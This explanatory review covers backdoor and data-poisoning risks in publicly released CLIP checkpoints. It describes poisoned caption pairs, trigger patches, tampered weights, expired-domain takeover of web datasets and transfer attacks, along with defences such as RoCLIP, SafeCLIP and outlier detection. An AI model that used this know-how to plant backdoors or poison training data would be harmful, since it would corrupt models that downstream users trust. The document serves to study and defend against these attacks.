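# Security risks of fine-tuning from publicly released vision-language model checkpoints

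## How CLIP checkpoints are trained, shared and adapted

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI released the first version in 2021, and the name now also covers models that other groups have built to the same design. Training such a model from scratch takes hundreds of millions of captioned images and a great deal of computing power, so most users instead download a checkpoint, which is a file of trained model weights, and adapt it to their own task, such as sorting photographs for an insurer.

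Security researchers worry that someone may have planted false examples in a checkpoint's training data or altered its weights before publishing it. Even if nobody has tampered with a checkpoint, attackers can download it and search it for weaknesses that models fine-tuned from it are likely to share. Users often continue training a checkpoint on their own data, and much of the research examines how far each kind of attack survives that training.

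### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP model has two networks. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length, so the two can be compared. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

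The measure of closeness is cosine similarity: scale each embedding to length one and take the dot product, which gives 1 for embeddings that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In the notation of Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, an audit of backdoored CLIP models, the score of an image $x$ and a text $t$ is

$$s(x,t)=\gamma\,\frac{f_V(x)^{\top}f_T(t)}{\lVert f_V(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(t)\rVert}$$

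Here $f_V$ is the image encoder, $f_T$ is the text encoder, and the double bars denote the length of an embedding. The factor $\gamma$ is the logit scale, a positive number learned along with the model's weights; Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. Other papers divide by a "temperature", $1/\gamma$, instead of multiplying by $\gamma$.

Training runs on batches of $N$ pairs, $(x_1,t_1)$ to $(x_N,t_N)$. The model scores every image in the batch against every caption, which makes $N^2$ scores $s_{ij}=s(x_i,t_j)$, and only the $N$ scores with $i=j$ belong to true pairs. The symmetric contrastive loss is

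$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$, out of all the images in the batch. The loss is symmetric because it weights both directions equally. If every score were the same, each fraction would be $1/N$ and the loss would be $\log N$. The loss approaches zero as the score of each true pair rises further above the scores of the mismatched pairs.

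This formula uses the pairing of image and caption as its only label, so it does not check whether the caption is true. If a photograph of a stop sign is paired with the word "banana", training pulls the two embeddings together just as it would for an accurate caption. This makes CLIP a natural target for data poisoning, which means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model misbehaves.

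### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can label images with no further training, and this is called zero-shot classification. A user writes one description for each class, for instance "a photo of a stop sign", and the model chooses the description whose embedding lies closest to that of the image. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement presented this as the model's main attraction, since a new classifier takes no more than a list of names. For a probability, one puts the scores through the same kind of fraction as in the loss. With class descriptions $t_1$ to $t_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

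$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,t_k)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{s(x,t_m)}}$$

In an invented example with two classes and a logit scale of 100, a photograph of a stop sign has a similarity of 0.28 to "stop sign" and 0.22 to "banana". Multiplying by the scale gives scores of 28 and 22. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so the probability of "stop sign" is $1/(1+e^{-6})$, or about 99.8%.

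Now suppose the model has a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The label the attacker wants, here "banana", is the target class. When someone adds the trigger to the photograph, the similarity to "stop sign" stays at 0.28 while the similarity to "banana" rises to 0.31. "Banana" is now ahead by 3 points, so its probability is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, about 95%.

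The attack raised the image's similarity to "banana" by 0.09, on a range from −1 to 1, and left its similarity to "stop sign" unchanged. Such a small change can make the model confident because the logit scale is large. At a logit scale of 1, the original gap of 0.06 would have given "stop sign" a probability of only 51.5%. The logit scale does not affect the ranking of the classes, so "banana" would rank first after the attack at either scale.

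### How the weights reach users

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but not the training data. According to OpenAI's *Model Card* for the ViT-B/32 version, the image-text pairs came partly from a crawl of websites and partly from existing collections such as YFCC100M. The company filtered out sites with excessively violent or adult images but otherwise gathered the data "in a mostly non-interventionist manner". It does not intend to release the dataset, so outsiders cannot search it for planted pairs.

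OpenCLIP later provided an open-source version of the training code, which the research organisation LAION has used to train checkpoints on its own data and publish them. According to LAION's *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, the LAION-5B dataset holds 5.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION first filtered the pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to remove those whose captions had little to do with their images. Such a filter does little to stop a deliberate attacker, who can use the same public weights to check how a pair scores before putting it online.

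Most people download the checkpoint files from a model hub, a site that hosts weights for anyone to download. The largest is Hugging Face, where OpenAI's page for ViT-B/32 showed 23.7 million downloads in the month to 26 July 2026. A Hugging Face listing from 30 April 2026 showed 28.8 million downloads for the larger ViT-L/14. The same listing showed 2.4 million for FashionCLIP and 831,000 for Microsoft's BiomedCLIP, two models for specialised fields. By 23 August, the figure on OpenAI's *Model Card* page for ViT-L/14 had fallen to 6.4 million.

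A fall of more than three quarters in four months probably has more to do with how downloads are counted than with how many people use the model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts every request for one particular file, by default a small configuration file, so a server that requests it every hour adds 24 downloads a day. To reduce this noise, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted at most one download per user per day. Its rankings also included only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using. ViT-L/14 still ranked fourth among all models in the hub's recorded history, with 2.1% of downloads. This ranking is better evidence of real use than the monthly figures, but it covers only the model's first year.

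Derived models are another sign of reuse. In July 2026, the hub listed zer0int's *CLIP-GmP-Reword-ViT-L-14* as one of 134 fine-tuned versions of its base model. It is a reworked version of an earlier fine-tune, ultimately derived from OpenAI's ViT-L/14. LAION's large ViT-g/14 had five listed fine-tunes at about the same time. Neither count includes adaptations that companies keep private.

In its model card, OpenAI declares any deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, out of scope because the model's performance varies too much with the choice of classes.

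### Ways of reusing a checkpoint

Methods of reusing a checkpoint differ in how much of it they change. This matters for security because a planted behaviour is stored in the weights, so a user who never changes them cannot remove it by accident.

| Way of reuse | What the user trains | The downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | Nothing | Unchanged, both encoders in use |
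| Linear probe | A simple classifier on the image embeddings | Unchanged, text encoder not in use |
| Prompt learning | A small added input | Unchanged, both encoders in use |
| Frozen image encoder in a large vision-language model | A connecting layer and often the language model | Image encoder unchanged, text encoder not in use |
| LoRA | Small matrices added to the encoders | Originals unchanged, but the encoders' output changes |
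| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | All free to change |

ViT-B/32 produces embeddings of 512 numbers, so a linear probe for ten classes has only 5,130 parameters, compared with about 151 million in the checkpoint. The probe's only input is the embedding. If a backdoored encoder gives triggered images embeddings close to those of real bananas, a probe that has learned to recognise bananas will most likely classify those images as bananas too, even though the user trained it on clean data.

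Prompt learning usually replaces the hand-written words "a photo of a" in the text input with a few vectors, which the user adjusts until the class descriptions fit their labelled images. Some variants also add trainable inputs to the image encoder. The weights of both encoders stay fixed.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) alters what the encoders compute. The user trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, for a weight matrix $W$, and the model then uses $W+BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 768 by 768 and the thin matrices have a rank of 16, the user trains about 25,000 numbers instead of 590,000. In a small public example, *CLIP Fine-tuned* (rishi506) adapts ViT-B/32 at that rank to classify customers' photographs of cars as dented, scratched, badly crashed or intact, with a test accuracy of about 70%.

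Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights on the user's own data, though it can change them only slightly. DGurgurov, in *CLIP ViT Base Patch32 Fine-tuned on Oxford Pets*, trained all 151 million parameters to recognise cat and dog breeds, using four passes over the data and a learning rate of 0.000003, and reached 93.7% accuracy. Low learning rates are normal in full fine-tuning because users want to keep most of what the model has already learned. Users can also train only part of the model. The checkpoints in *ViT L 14 openai* come from training the whole image encoder while keeping the text encoder frozen.

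A large vision-language model is a language model that takes images through an attached image encoder. The survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 among those that join CLIP's image encoder to a language model from the LLaMA series. Developers often leave the encoder frozen and train the parts that process its output. People who chat with the finished system may not know that it contains a CLIP checkpoint.

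A backdoor's success can depend as much on which output a system reads as on which weights have changed. Xiang and colleagues reproduced five CLIP backdoors from earlier papers, froze the resulting checkpoints and varied only how a downstream system used them. For three of the five, the attack succeeded almost every time when the system classified images from their embeddings. In image–text retrieval, where a system matches texts with images, the success measure for the same three checkpoints was 0.0001. The audit used one model size and mainly one small image dataset, so the exact figures may not hold for other models and datasets. Even so, a backdoor's success rate applies to a checkpoint in a particular use, so readers need to know which use the experimenters tested.

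### Four points of entry

An attacker can target a checkpoint's user by tampering with the pretraining data, the weights before release, or the downloaded file, or by using the public weights as a stand-in for the user's own model when designing attacks.

Tampering with pretraining data takes the least access. People build training sets from captioned images on the open web, so an attacker can publish images and captions in the hope that a crawler collects them. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) calls this attacker a weak adversary, one who can add a small fraction of the samples but has no access to the model's parameters. The attacker never sees the rest of the dataset or the training run, and does not know who will download the model or what they will use it for. They can influence what the model learns only through the ordinary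 training loss on the few examples they add.

Someone who publishes a checkpoint has much more power. They can start from OpenAI's clean weights, train them further towards the behaviour they want, and test and refine the result before releasing the file. Xiang and colleagues' threat model assumes that this provider can change the weights but not the architecture, the tokenizer that splits text into units, or anything in the victim's system after release. The provider also does not normally see the user's fine-tuning data and may have to guess the classes, so the planted change has to survive training that the attacker cannot observe. Attackers may also have goals other than causing wrong labels. For example, some researchers have altered checkpoints so that the fine-tuned model leaks its training data.

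The third attacker interferes with the file on its way from the publisher to the user, for example through a copy on another site or an upload under a similar name. The loading function in *open clip*, a copy of the OpenCLIP code, accepts either the name of a known model or the path of a weight file on disk, and leaves the user to check where that file came from. Because this attacker controls the whole file, they can substitute backdoored weights or use a file format that can run code on loading, in which case the attack is on the computer rather than the model. They don't need to know anything about the user's task or data.

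A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does, is a good defence against substitution. The CLIP loader in *Source code for pyiqa.archs.clip_model*, part of the image-quality library IQA-PyTorch, computes the hash of the downloaded file and stops with an error if the value is wrong. *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)*, a third-party copy, also offers a download tool that verifies the hash. A match proves that the user has the file the publisher released, but it does not rule out problems already present in the publisher's weights.

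The last attacker does not tamper with anything. They download the same public checkpoint as the victim and use it to compute adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make an unaltered model fail. They hope these will also fool the model the victim has fine-tuned from that checkpoint. Yang and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know a model's weights and training, from black-box attackers, who can only send it inputs and see its outputs. This attacker falls between the two, with complete knowledge of the public checkpoint but possibly no access to the fine-tuned model. They control the images they submit but never see the victim's weights or fine-tuning data. Inspecting the checkpoint for backdoors does not prevent this attack, because the attack does not use one.

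### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Experimenters usually report two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, with no trigger, that it labels correctly. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the model's label for $x$, $x'$ for the attacked version of $x$, $y$ for the true label and $y^{\star}$ for the target class. Then

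$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x'_i)=y^{\star}\right],\qquad \text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

where $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of attacked and ordinary test images, and the symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Where an attacker would be content with any wrong answer, researchers often report how far accuracy falls on the attacked images instead.

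ASR can be above zero even for a clean model. If the test images include members of the target class, the model will label those correctly, and each correct label will count as a successful attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Xiang and colleagues measured an ASR of about 10% with both encoders clean, as expected if a tenth of the images belonged to the target class. With a thousand equally common classes, this baseline would be 0.1%. Some experimenters leave the target class out of the test for this reason.

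Clean accuracy measures how well a checkpoint performs its task, but a normal value is no evidence that the checkpoint lacks a backdoor. Two checkpoints that give the same label to every image without a trigger have identical clean accuracy, yet one may have an ASR near zero and the other an ASR of 100%. A larger test set does not help unless it contains the trigger, and a user who does not know the trigger has no reason to include it. Attackers who alter weights also deliberately train to keep clean accuracy high, since few people use a checkpoint that performs badly. An unexplained drop in clean accuracy would be a reason for suspicion, but careless training also causes drops.

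The user can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) instead, because that requires knowing both the trigger and the target class. The researchers who publish these rates know both because they planted the backdoors themselves.

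## Experiments that poison the pretraining data

Training a model on false captions is the most direct way to find out whether such captions on the web could corrupt a checkpoint. Researchers add poisoned pairs to a set of image–caption pairs, train a CLIP model on it from scratch and compare it with a model trained on the clean set. Since they control the data, they can trace a new error to the pairs they added.

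These experiments require a lot of computing time. Carlini and Terzis (2021) reported in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* that training one model took about 100 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on 3 million image-text pairs and 600 on 15 million. At that rate, training on 400 million pairs, the size of OpenAI's dataset, would take about 16,000 GPU-hours per model, and measuring an attack's success rate reliably requires dozens of models. Researchers have therefore run these experiments on much smaller datasets than those used to train the leading checkpoints.

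### Three false captions in three million

Carlini and Terzis were the first to poison models of this kind. They used CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder and two datasets of captioned web images, Conceptual Captions (3 million pairs) and a subset of YFCC (15 million pairs). Earlier attacks on ordinary image classifiers had required poisoning about 1% of the training data on average, which would be 4 million images in OpenAI's dataset.

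Carlini and Terzis's simpler attack, targeted poisoning, makes the model mislabel one particular image. The attacker picks the image and a wrong label, say "basketball" for a photograph of a dog, and adds copies of the photograph with captions about basketball to the training data. They chose the wrong labels at random from the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, then trained 32 models and counted how many gave the chosen label.

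With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, the attack worked 40% of the time in zero-shot classification. That is about 13 models out of 32, so the true rate could plausibly be between 25% and 60%. Even 25% is far above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance. In the larger dataset, the attack worked about 20% of the time with 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million. None of the poisoned models had a statistically significant drop in zero-shot accuracy.

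Targeted poisoning only works on an image that the attacker chose before training. A backdoor can work on any image that contains the attacker's trigger, but it requires more poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis put the same small patch, covering less than 1% of the picture, on many different images and gave them captions about the target class. When these made up 0.01% of the data, or 300 of the 3 million pairs, the zero-shot attack success rate was about 50%.

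### Why the captions have to vary

When an attacker mislabels an image in ordinary supervised training, the model can fit the example only by learning the wrong label. With CLIP's loss, training can fit a mismatched pair, such as a dog photograph and a basketball caption, by moving either embedding towards the other, or moving both. The attacker wants the image embedding to move, because the victim will write their own class descriptions or may not use the text encoder at all.

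Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the target image with many different captions about the same class. Changing one image embedding is simpler than changing the embedding of every caption. A small calculation makes this clearer. Treat the embeddings as vectors that can move freely, with $u$ for the image and $v_1$ to $v_m$ for the captions, all of length one. The total similarity that training tries to raise is

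$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{m}u\cdot v_k,\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial u}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}v_k,\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial v_k}=u$$

Training pulls the image toward all $m$ captions at once. If the captions mean similar things, their vectors point in similar directions, so the combined pull on the image has a strength of nearly $m$, while the pull on each caption is only 1. If the attacker had repeated one caption $m$ times, the pull on that caption would also be $m$, and training would not favour moving the image over moving the caption.

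Real encoders share their weights across all inputs, so the text encoder could in principle shift the embeddings of all basketball captions at once. But the dataset also contains genuine basketball photographs with similar captions, which keep the text embeddings from shifting. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned images also vary but share the trigger, so the easiest change to the image encoder is to associate the trigger with the meaning of the captions.

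The captions do not all have to fit the class. Carlini and Terzis searched the training set for captions containing the class name. Some described something else, such as a basketball hoop on the side of a house, but enough fit the class for the attack to work.

### Measuring a backdoor with fewer models

Researchers can test targeted poisoning on several images with a single model, but each model can hold only one backdoor of this kind. Measuring ASR at three poisoning rates, with 32 models for each, took about 10,000 GPU-hours. To test more conditions, Carlini and Terzis introduced the backdoor z-score, which varies less between models than ASR does.

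They first measure how similar the embeddings of unrelated photographs are, pair by pair. Then they add the trigger to every photograph and measure again. The z-score is the rise in average similarity, counted in standard deviations of the ordinary similarities. With $u$ and $v$ for two photographs and $\oplus\, b$ for adding the trigger,

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\cos\left(f_V(u\oplus b),f_V(v\oplus b)\right)-\operatorname{mean}\,\cos\left(f_V(u),f_V(v)\right)}{\operatorname{sd}\,\cos\left(f_V(u),f_V(v)\right)}$$

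With 0.01% of the data poisoned, the average similarity was about 0.1 for ordinary pairs of photographs and 0.78 for pairs with the trigger. Carlini and Terzis report this difference as five standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation about 0.14. Their printed formula divides by the variance, but they evidently meant the standard deviation, because dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37 rather than 5.

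Eight models per setting were enough with this measure. A high score means the trigger dominates the embedding, whatever else is in the picture. The measure is a less direct test of success than ASR because a high score does not prove that images with the trigger end up near the target class.

### Number or share

If an attack depends on the share of poisoned data, planting a backdoor at the 0.01% rate would take 40,000 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 400 million. If it depends on the number of poisoned pairs, 300 might be enough.

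To compare the effects of the number and share of poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis fixed the number and varied the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score stayed almost constant between 50,000 and 3 million pairs, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, the attack remained strong up to a million pairs but weakened at 2 and 3 million. The number therefore mattered more than the share within this range, though the attack with 300 poisoned pairs could also weaken at a scale nobody has tested.

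Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, did the reverse and enlarged the dataset while keeping the poisoned share fixed. Attack success rose with the number of poisoned pairs, then levelled off. If only the share mattered, success should not have risen. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) makes the same case for language models, though in its experiments further training on clean data weakened the attack somewhat.

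The results for targeted poisoning fit this pattern less well. Fifteen poisoned pairs in 15 million worked half as often as three in 3 million, although the share was the same. With so few models, chance may explain much of the gap. The YFCC captions are also noisier, and Yao and colleagues needed more poisoned pairs on YFCC than on Conceptual Captions to reach similar success with their backdoors.

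Model size had a clearer effect. Carlini and Terzis could not afford to train larger models, so they looked for a trend among smaller ones. They could not backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. At 5 million, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and at 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. Larger models were more accurate and learned the backdoor more reliably. If the trend holds, OpenAI's ViT-B/32, with 151 million parameters, should be at least as easy to backdoor as the largest model they tested.

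These trends give no reason to think that scale protects the leading checkpoints. But the step from 3 million pairs to 400 million is much larger than any the experiments covered. The experimenters also put the poisoned pairs directly into the training set. A real attacker would first have to get them past a crawler and its filters, though later work suggests that this is cheap.

### When a linear probe escapes

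Carlini and Terzis also trained linear probes on their poisoned encoders, using 50,000 ImageNet images. Whenever targeted poisoning succeeded against zero-shot classification, it also succeeded against the probe. A backdoor, however, could succeed against zero-shot classification and fail against a probe on the same model. They could not explain this difference.

A later study, *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), suggests a possible reason. It repeated Carlini and Terzis's attack on half a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 500 of them poisoned, and tested linear classifiers trained on the resulting encoders. The attack succeeded 94% of the time when the target class was "street sign" and 96% when it was "ski mask", but almost never when it was either of two dog breeds or a kind of parrot.

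Zhang, Liu and colleagues attributed the failures to the small number of training pairs about those three classes. The poisoned pairs link the trigger to the class name, but a linear probe ignores class names and learns only where the embeddings of real images of the class lie. If the model has seen few parrots captioned with the word "lorikeet", the name and the birds may have quite different embeddings, and an image with the trigger will end up near the name but not the birds. The trigger would still fool a zero-shot classifier, which compares images with the name. This fits what Carlini and Terzis found, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not report zero-shot results for the same models, so their explanation remains a guess.

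CorruptEncoder raised the ASR for the three difficult classes to between 57% and 89% by adding a second kind of poisoned pair, which links pictures of real objects from the target class to its name. Relying on a linear probe for protection would therefore be unwise, because a probe that resists a simple attack on a rare class may fail when the attacker uses some of the poisoned pairs to teach the model that class.

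Most of the CorruptEncoder experiments used encoders trained on images alone. These are harder to attack, and the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the data instead of 0.1%. In one test, they built three classification tasks that had little in common except the target class and trained a separate classifier for each on the same backdoored encoder. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on all three tasks. An attacker can therefore target users without knowing anything about their tasks, as long as the target class is among the labels.

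### Attacks through captions alone

Yao and colleagues' attack, ToxicTextCLIP, changes only the text. Its targeted form works like Carlini and Terzis's attack but uses more carefully chosen captions. Captions taken from real images of the target class often also describe surroundings that may have little to do with the class. Yao and colleagues selected captions whose background details suited the class, then used a text generator to produce more, because more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 usable captions in a collection of a million image-caption pairs.

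The test used 24 images, with 35 poisoned captions for each, in a training set of a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attack succeeded for 23 of the 24 images (95.83%), compared with 62.5% for an earlier method. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 33.4% to 32.2%.

The other form of ToxicTextCLIP is a backdoor with its trigger in the text. When someone adds the trigger phrase to a search query, the model returns images of the target class regardless of the rest of the query. On Conceptual Captions, the top result was an image of the attacker's choosing up to 98.68% of the time, compared with 0.38% for an unpoisoned model. This is a risk for image search, but users who keep only the image encoder, for a linear probe or a large vision-language model, never run the poisoned text encoder.

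### Training methods that resist poisoning

One defence is to look for poisoned pairs before training, for instance with an outlier detector. Another is to change the training so that the model doesn't learn from them. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, the first such method for CLIP. It relies on the observation that, early in training, the embeddings of poisoned images and their captions move closer together more slowly than those of genuine pairs.

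In every second or third pass through the data, RoCLIP matches each image with the caption most similar to it in a large random pool, instead of with its own caption. A dog photograph with a false caption about basketball will then usually get a caption about dogs, or at least not one about basketball. RoCLIP also makes random changes to the images and captions, such as cropping a picture or replacing a word with a synonym.

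On a million pairs, RoCLIP reduced the success of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5% and the backdoor's ASR from 78% to 0%. The random changes may account for much of this, since in a test on 100,000 pairs they alone reduced targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and the backdoor from 42.3% to 0.33%. RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 6.6%, almost a third lower than ordinary CLIP's 9.6%, although its developers described the two models' zero-shot accuracy as similar.

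The same three researchers soon proposed a replacement, SafeCLIP, in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023). SafeCLIP first trains the image and text encoders separately, which groups dog photographs with other dog photographs and basketball captions with other basketball captions, without yet linking images to captions. After one pass with the normal CLIP loss at a low learning rate, it measures how well each image fits its caption. It puts the best-fitting pairs in a "safe" set and trains the two encoders together only on those. It continues to train the encoders separately on the remaining pairs, and the safe set grows by 1% of the data after each pass.

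SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning to 0% on four datasets of up to 3 million pairs, and that of four kinds of backdoor to 5% or less. On average, its accuracy was about the same as ordinary CLIP's, while RoCLIP lost almost ten percentage points of zero-shot accuracy in the same tests. SafeCLIP increases training time by about 30%. When 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned, it could not separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, but the attacks above need far less poison than that.

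*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTCCLIP, a newer method that, like RoCLIP, gives images new captions from a pool. OTCCLIP compares parts of the image with individual words, while RoCLIP compares two whole embeddings, so OTCCLIP needs more computation. It reduced the success rate of most attacks to 0%.

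Experiments in four papers by three teams can be compared because they all used a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The figures are success rates for targeted poisoning.

| Test | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, introducing RoCLIP | 93.75% | 12.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, introducing SafeCLIP | 93.75% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
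| Zhang, Gao and colleagues, introducing OTCCLIP | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Yao and colleagues, attacking with ToxicTextCLIP | 95.83% | 70.83% | 64.17% | not tested |

RoCLIP's result ranges from 0% to 71%, depending on the test. Some of the differences are small, because the first three tests had only 16 target images. SafeCLIP's 6.25% is a single image, but RoCLIP's 56.25% is nine, too many to attribute to chance. Zhang, Gao and colleagues may have used a stronger attack, since they give their poisoning rate as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another. The SafeCLIP paper reported trouble at the higher rate.

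ToxicTextCLIP is the most serious challenge to these defences because its captions are designed to be convincing. When Yao and colleagues used the earlier, cruder attack, it succeeded 33% of the time against RoCLIP and 25% against SafeCLIP. Both defences assume that a poisoned caption will look out of place, which is less likely when the caption is convincing. OTCCLIP makes a similar assumption, and its developers did not test it against ToxicTextCLIP.

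The models in all these tests were also weak. SafeCLIP's undefended baseline model, trained on 3 million pairs, labelled 19.4% of ImageNet images correctly in zero-shot use, compared with about 76% for OpenAI's best CLIP model. A defence that sorts pairs by how well the image fits the caption might work better with a more capable model, but nobody has shown this at the scale of a leading release.

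Only the organisation that trains a checkpoint can use these methods. OpenAI released its first CLIP weights two years before RoCLIP appeared, so it could not have used RoCLIP to train them. People who download a checkpoint can only use its weights as they are or try to repair them, for example with CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on clean pairs. The attack experiments mostly measured zero-shot use and linear probes, which leave the downloaded weights unchanged, so they provide little evidence about whether a backdoor learned in pretraining would survive full fine-tuning on a user's own task.

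## What has been found in real datasets and released models

Other researchers have measured how hard it is to get poisoned pairs into data that someone else collects, and have searched public datasets and model hubs for signs of real attacks. They found a cheap way to insert poisoned pairs, an apparently accidental backdoor, and hundreds of model files containing malware.

### Buying part of a dataset

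LAION-400M and most other large image-caption datasets are lists of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves. People who train on them download the images from the original sites. The images behind LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and redistributing them would raise copyright and privacy problems. But the list fixes only the addresses and captions, so whoever controls a website can replace its images long after the maintainers compiled the list.

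When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, an attacker can register the name and serve new images at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could have taken over this way. They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Then they checked which expired names were for sale and ranked those by images per dollar.

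| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked about half the time when that share of the training data was poisoned. Their results suggest that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than the share, in which case an attacker would need far fewer than 41,000.

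This attacker can't edit the captions, which are fixed in the list, so they have to find captions that already mention the target class and replace their images. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 model on it. They succeeded 60% of the time in making the model mislabel particular images as one of ten ImageNet classes, and more than 90% of the time in making an image-safety filter treat a chosen picture as indecent.

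The LAION-400M test shows that targeted poisoning can work on a dataset about as large as the one OpenAI used for CLIP. The test used 1,000 poisoned images, or about 2.5 per million, while Carlini and Terzis's smallest attack used three, or about one per million. Because both the number and the share were higher, the test does not show which of them matters. It also did not include a backdoor.

An attack through expired domains only affects people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To measure how often people download the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, returning an error message instead of an image. By their conservative count, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month and Conceptual Captions at least 29 times a month.

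To check whether someone had already carried out the attack, the researchers also searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. Among the domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions, they found only one, and its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement in place of every image. They found none in LAION-400M. But 183 million of that dataset's images had changed at least slightly by August 2022, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand domains by hand, so they could have missed a small attack.

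Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, who then added a cryptographic hash of each image to six of the datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. When turned on, the option discards every image that differs from the original, which stops this attack completely.

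Checking images against their original hashes also discards many harmless ones, because websites often resize or recompress images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Users who want a large training set therefore have a reason to leave the check off. The check also can't detect images that were already malicious when the maintainers collected them.

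OpenAI has kept the list behind its own CLIP models private, so an attacker could not have used it to choose domains.

### Poisoned images as outliers

A dataset's maintainers can also look for poisoned pairs directly. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to do this without knowing the trigger or the target class. They first train a CLIP model on the suspect data, then use it to compute the embedding of every image.

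Images with the same trigger get similar embeddings, far from those of ordinary images. Huang and colleagues compare each image with a random batch of the data. If only one pair in 10,000 is poisoned, a batch of about a thousand will usually contain no other poisoned image, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours will be distant ordinary images. An ordinary image usually has close neighbours even in a small batch.

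Some ordinary images are also far from their neighbours, for instance because they show something rare. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing an image's isolation with that of its neighbours. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from an image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

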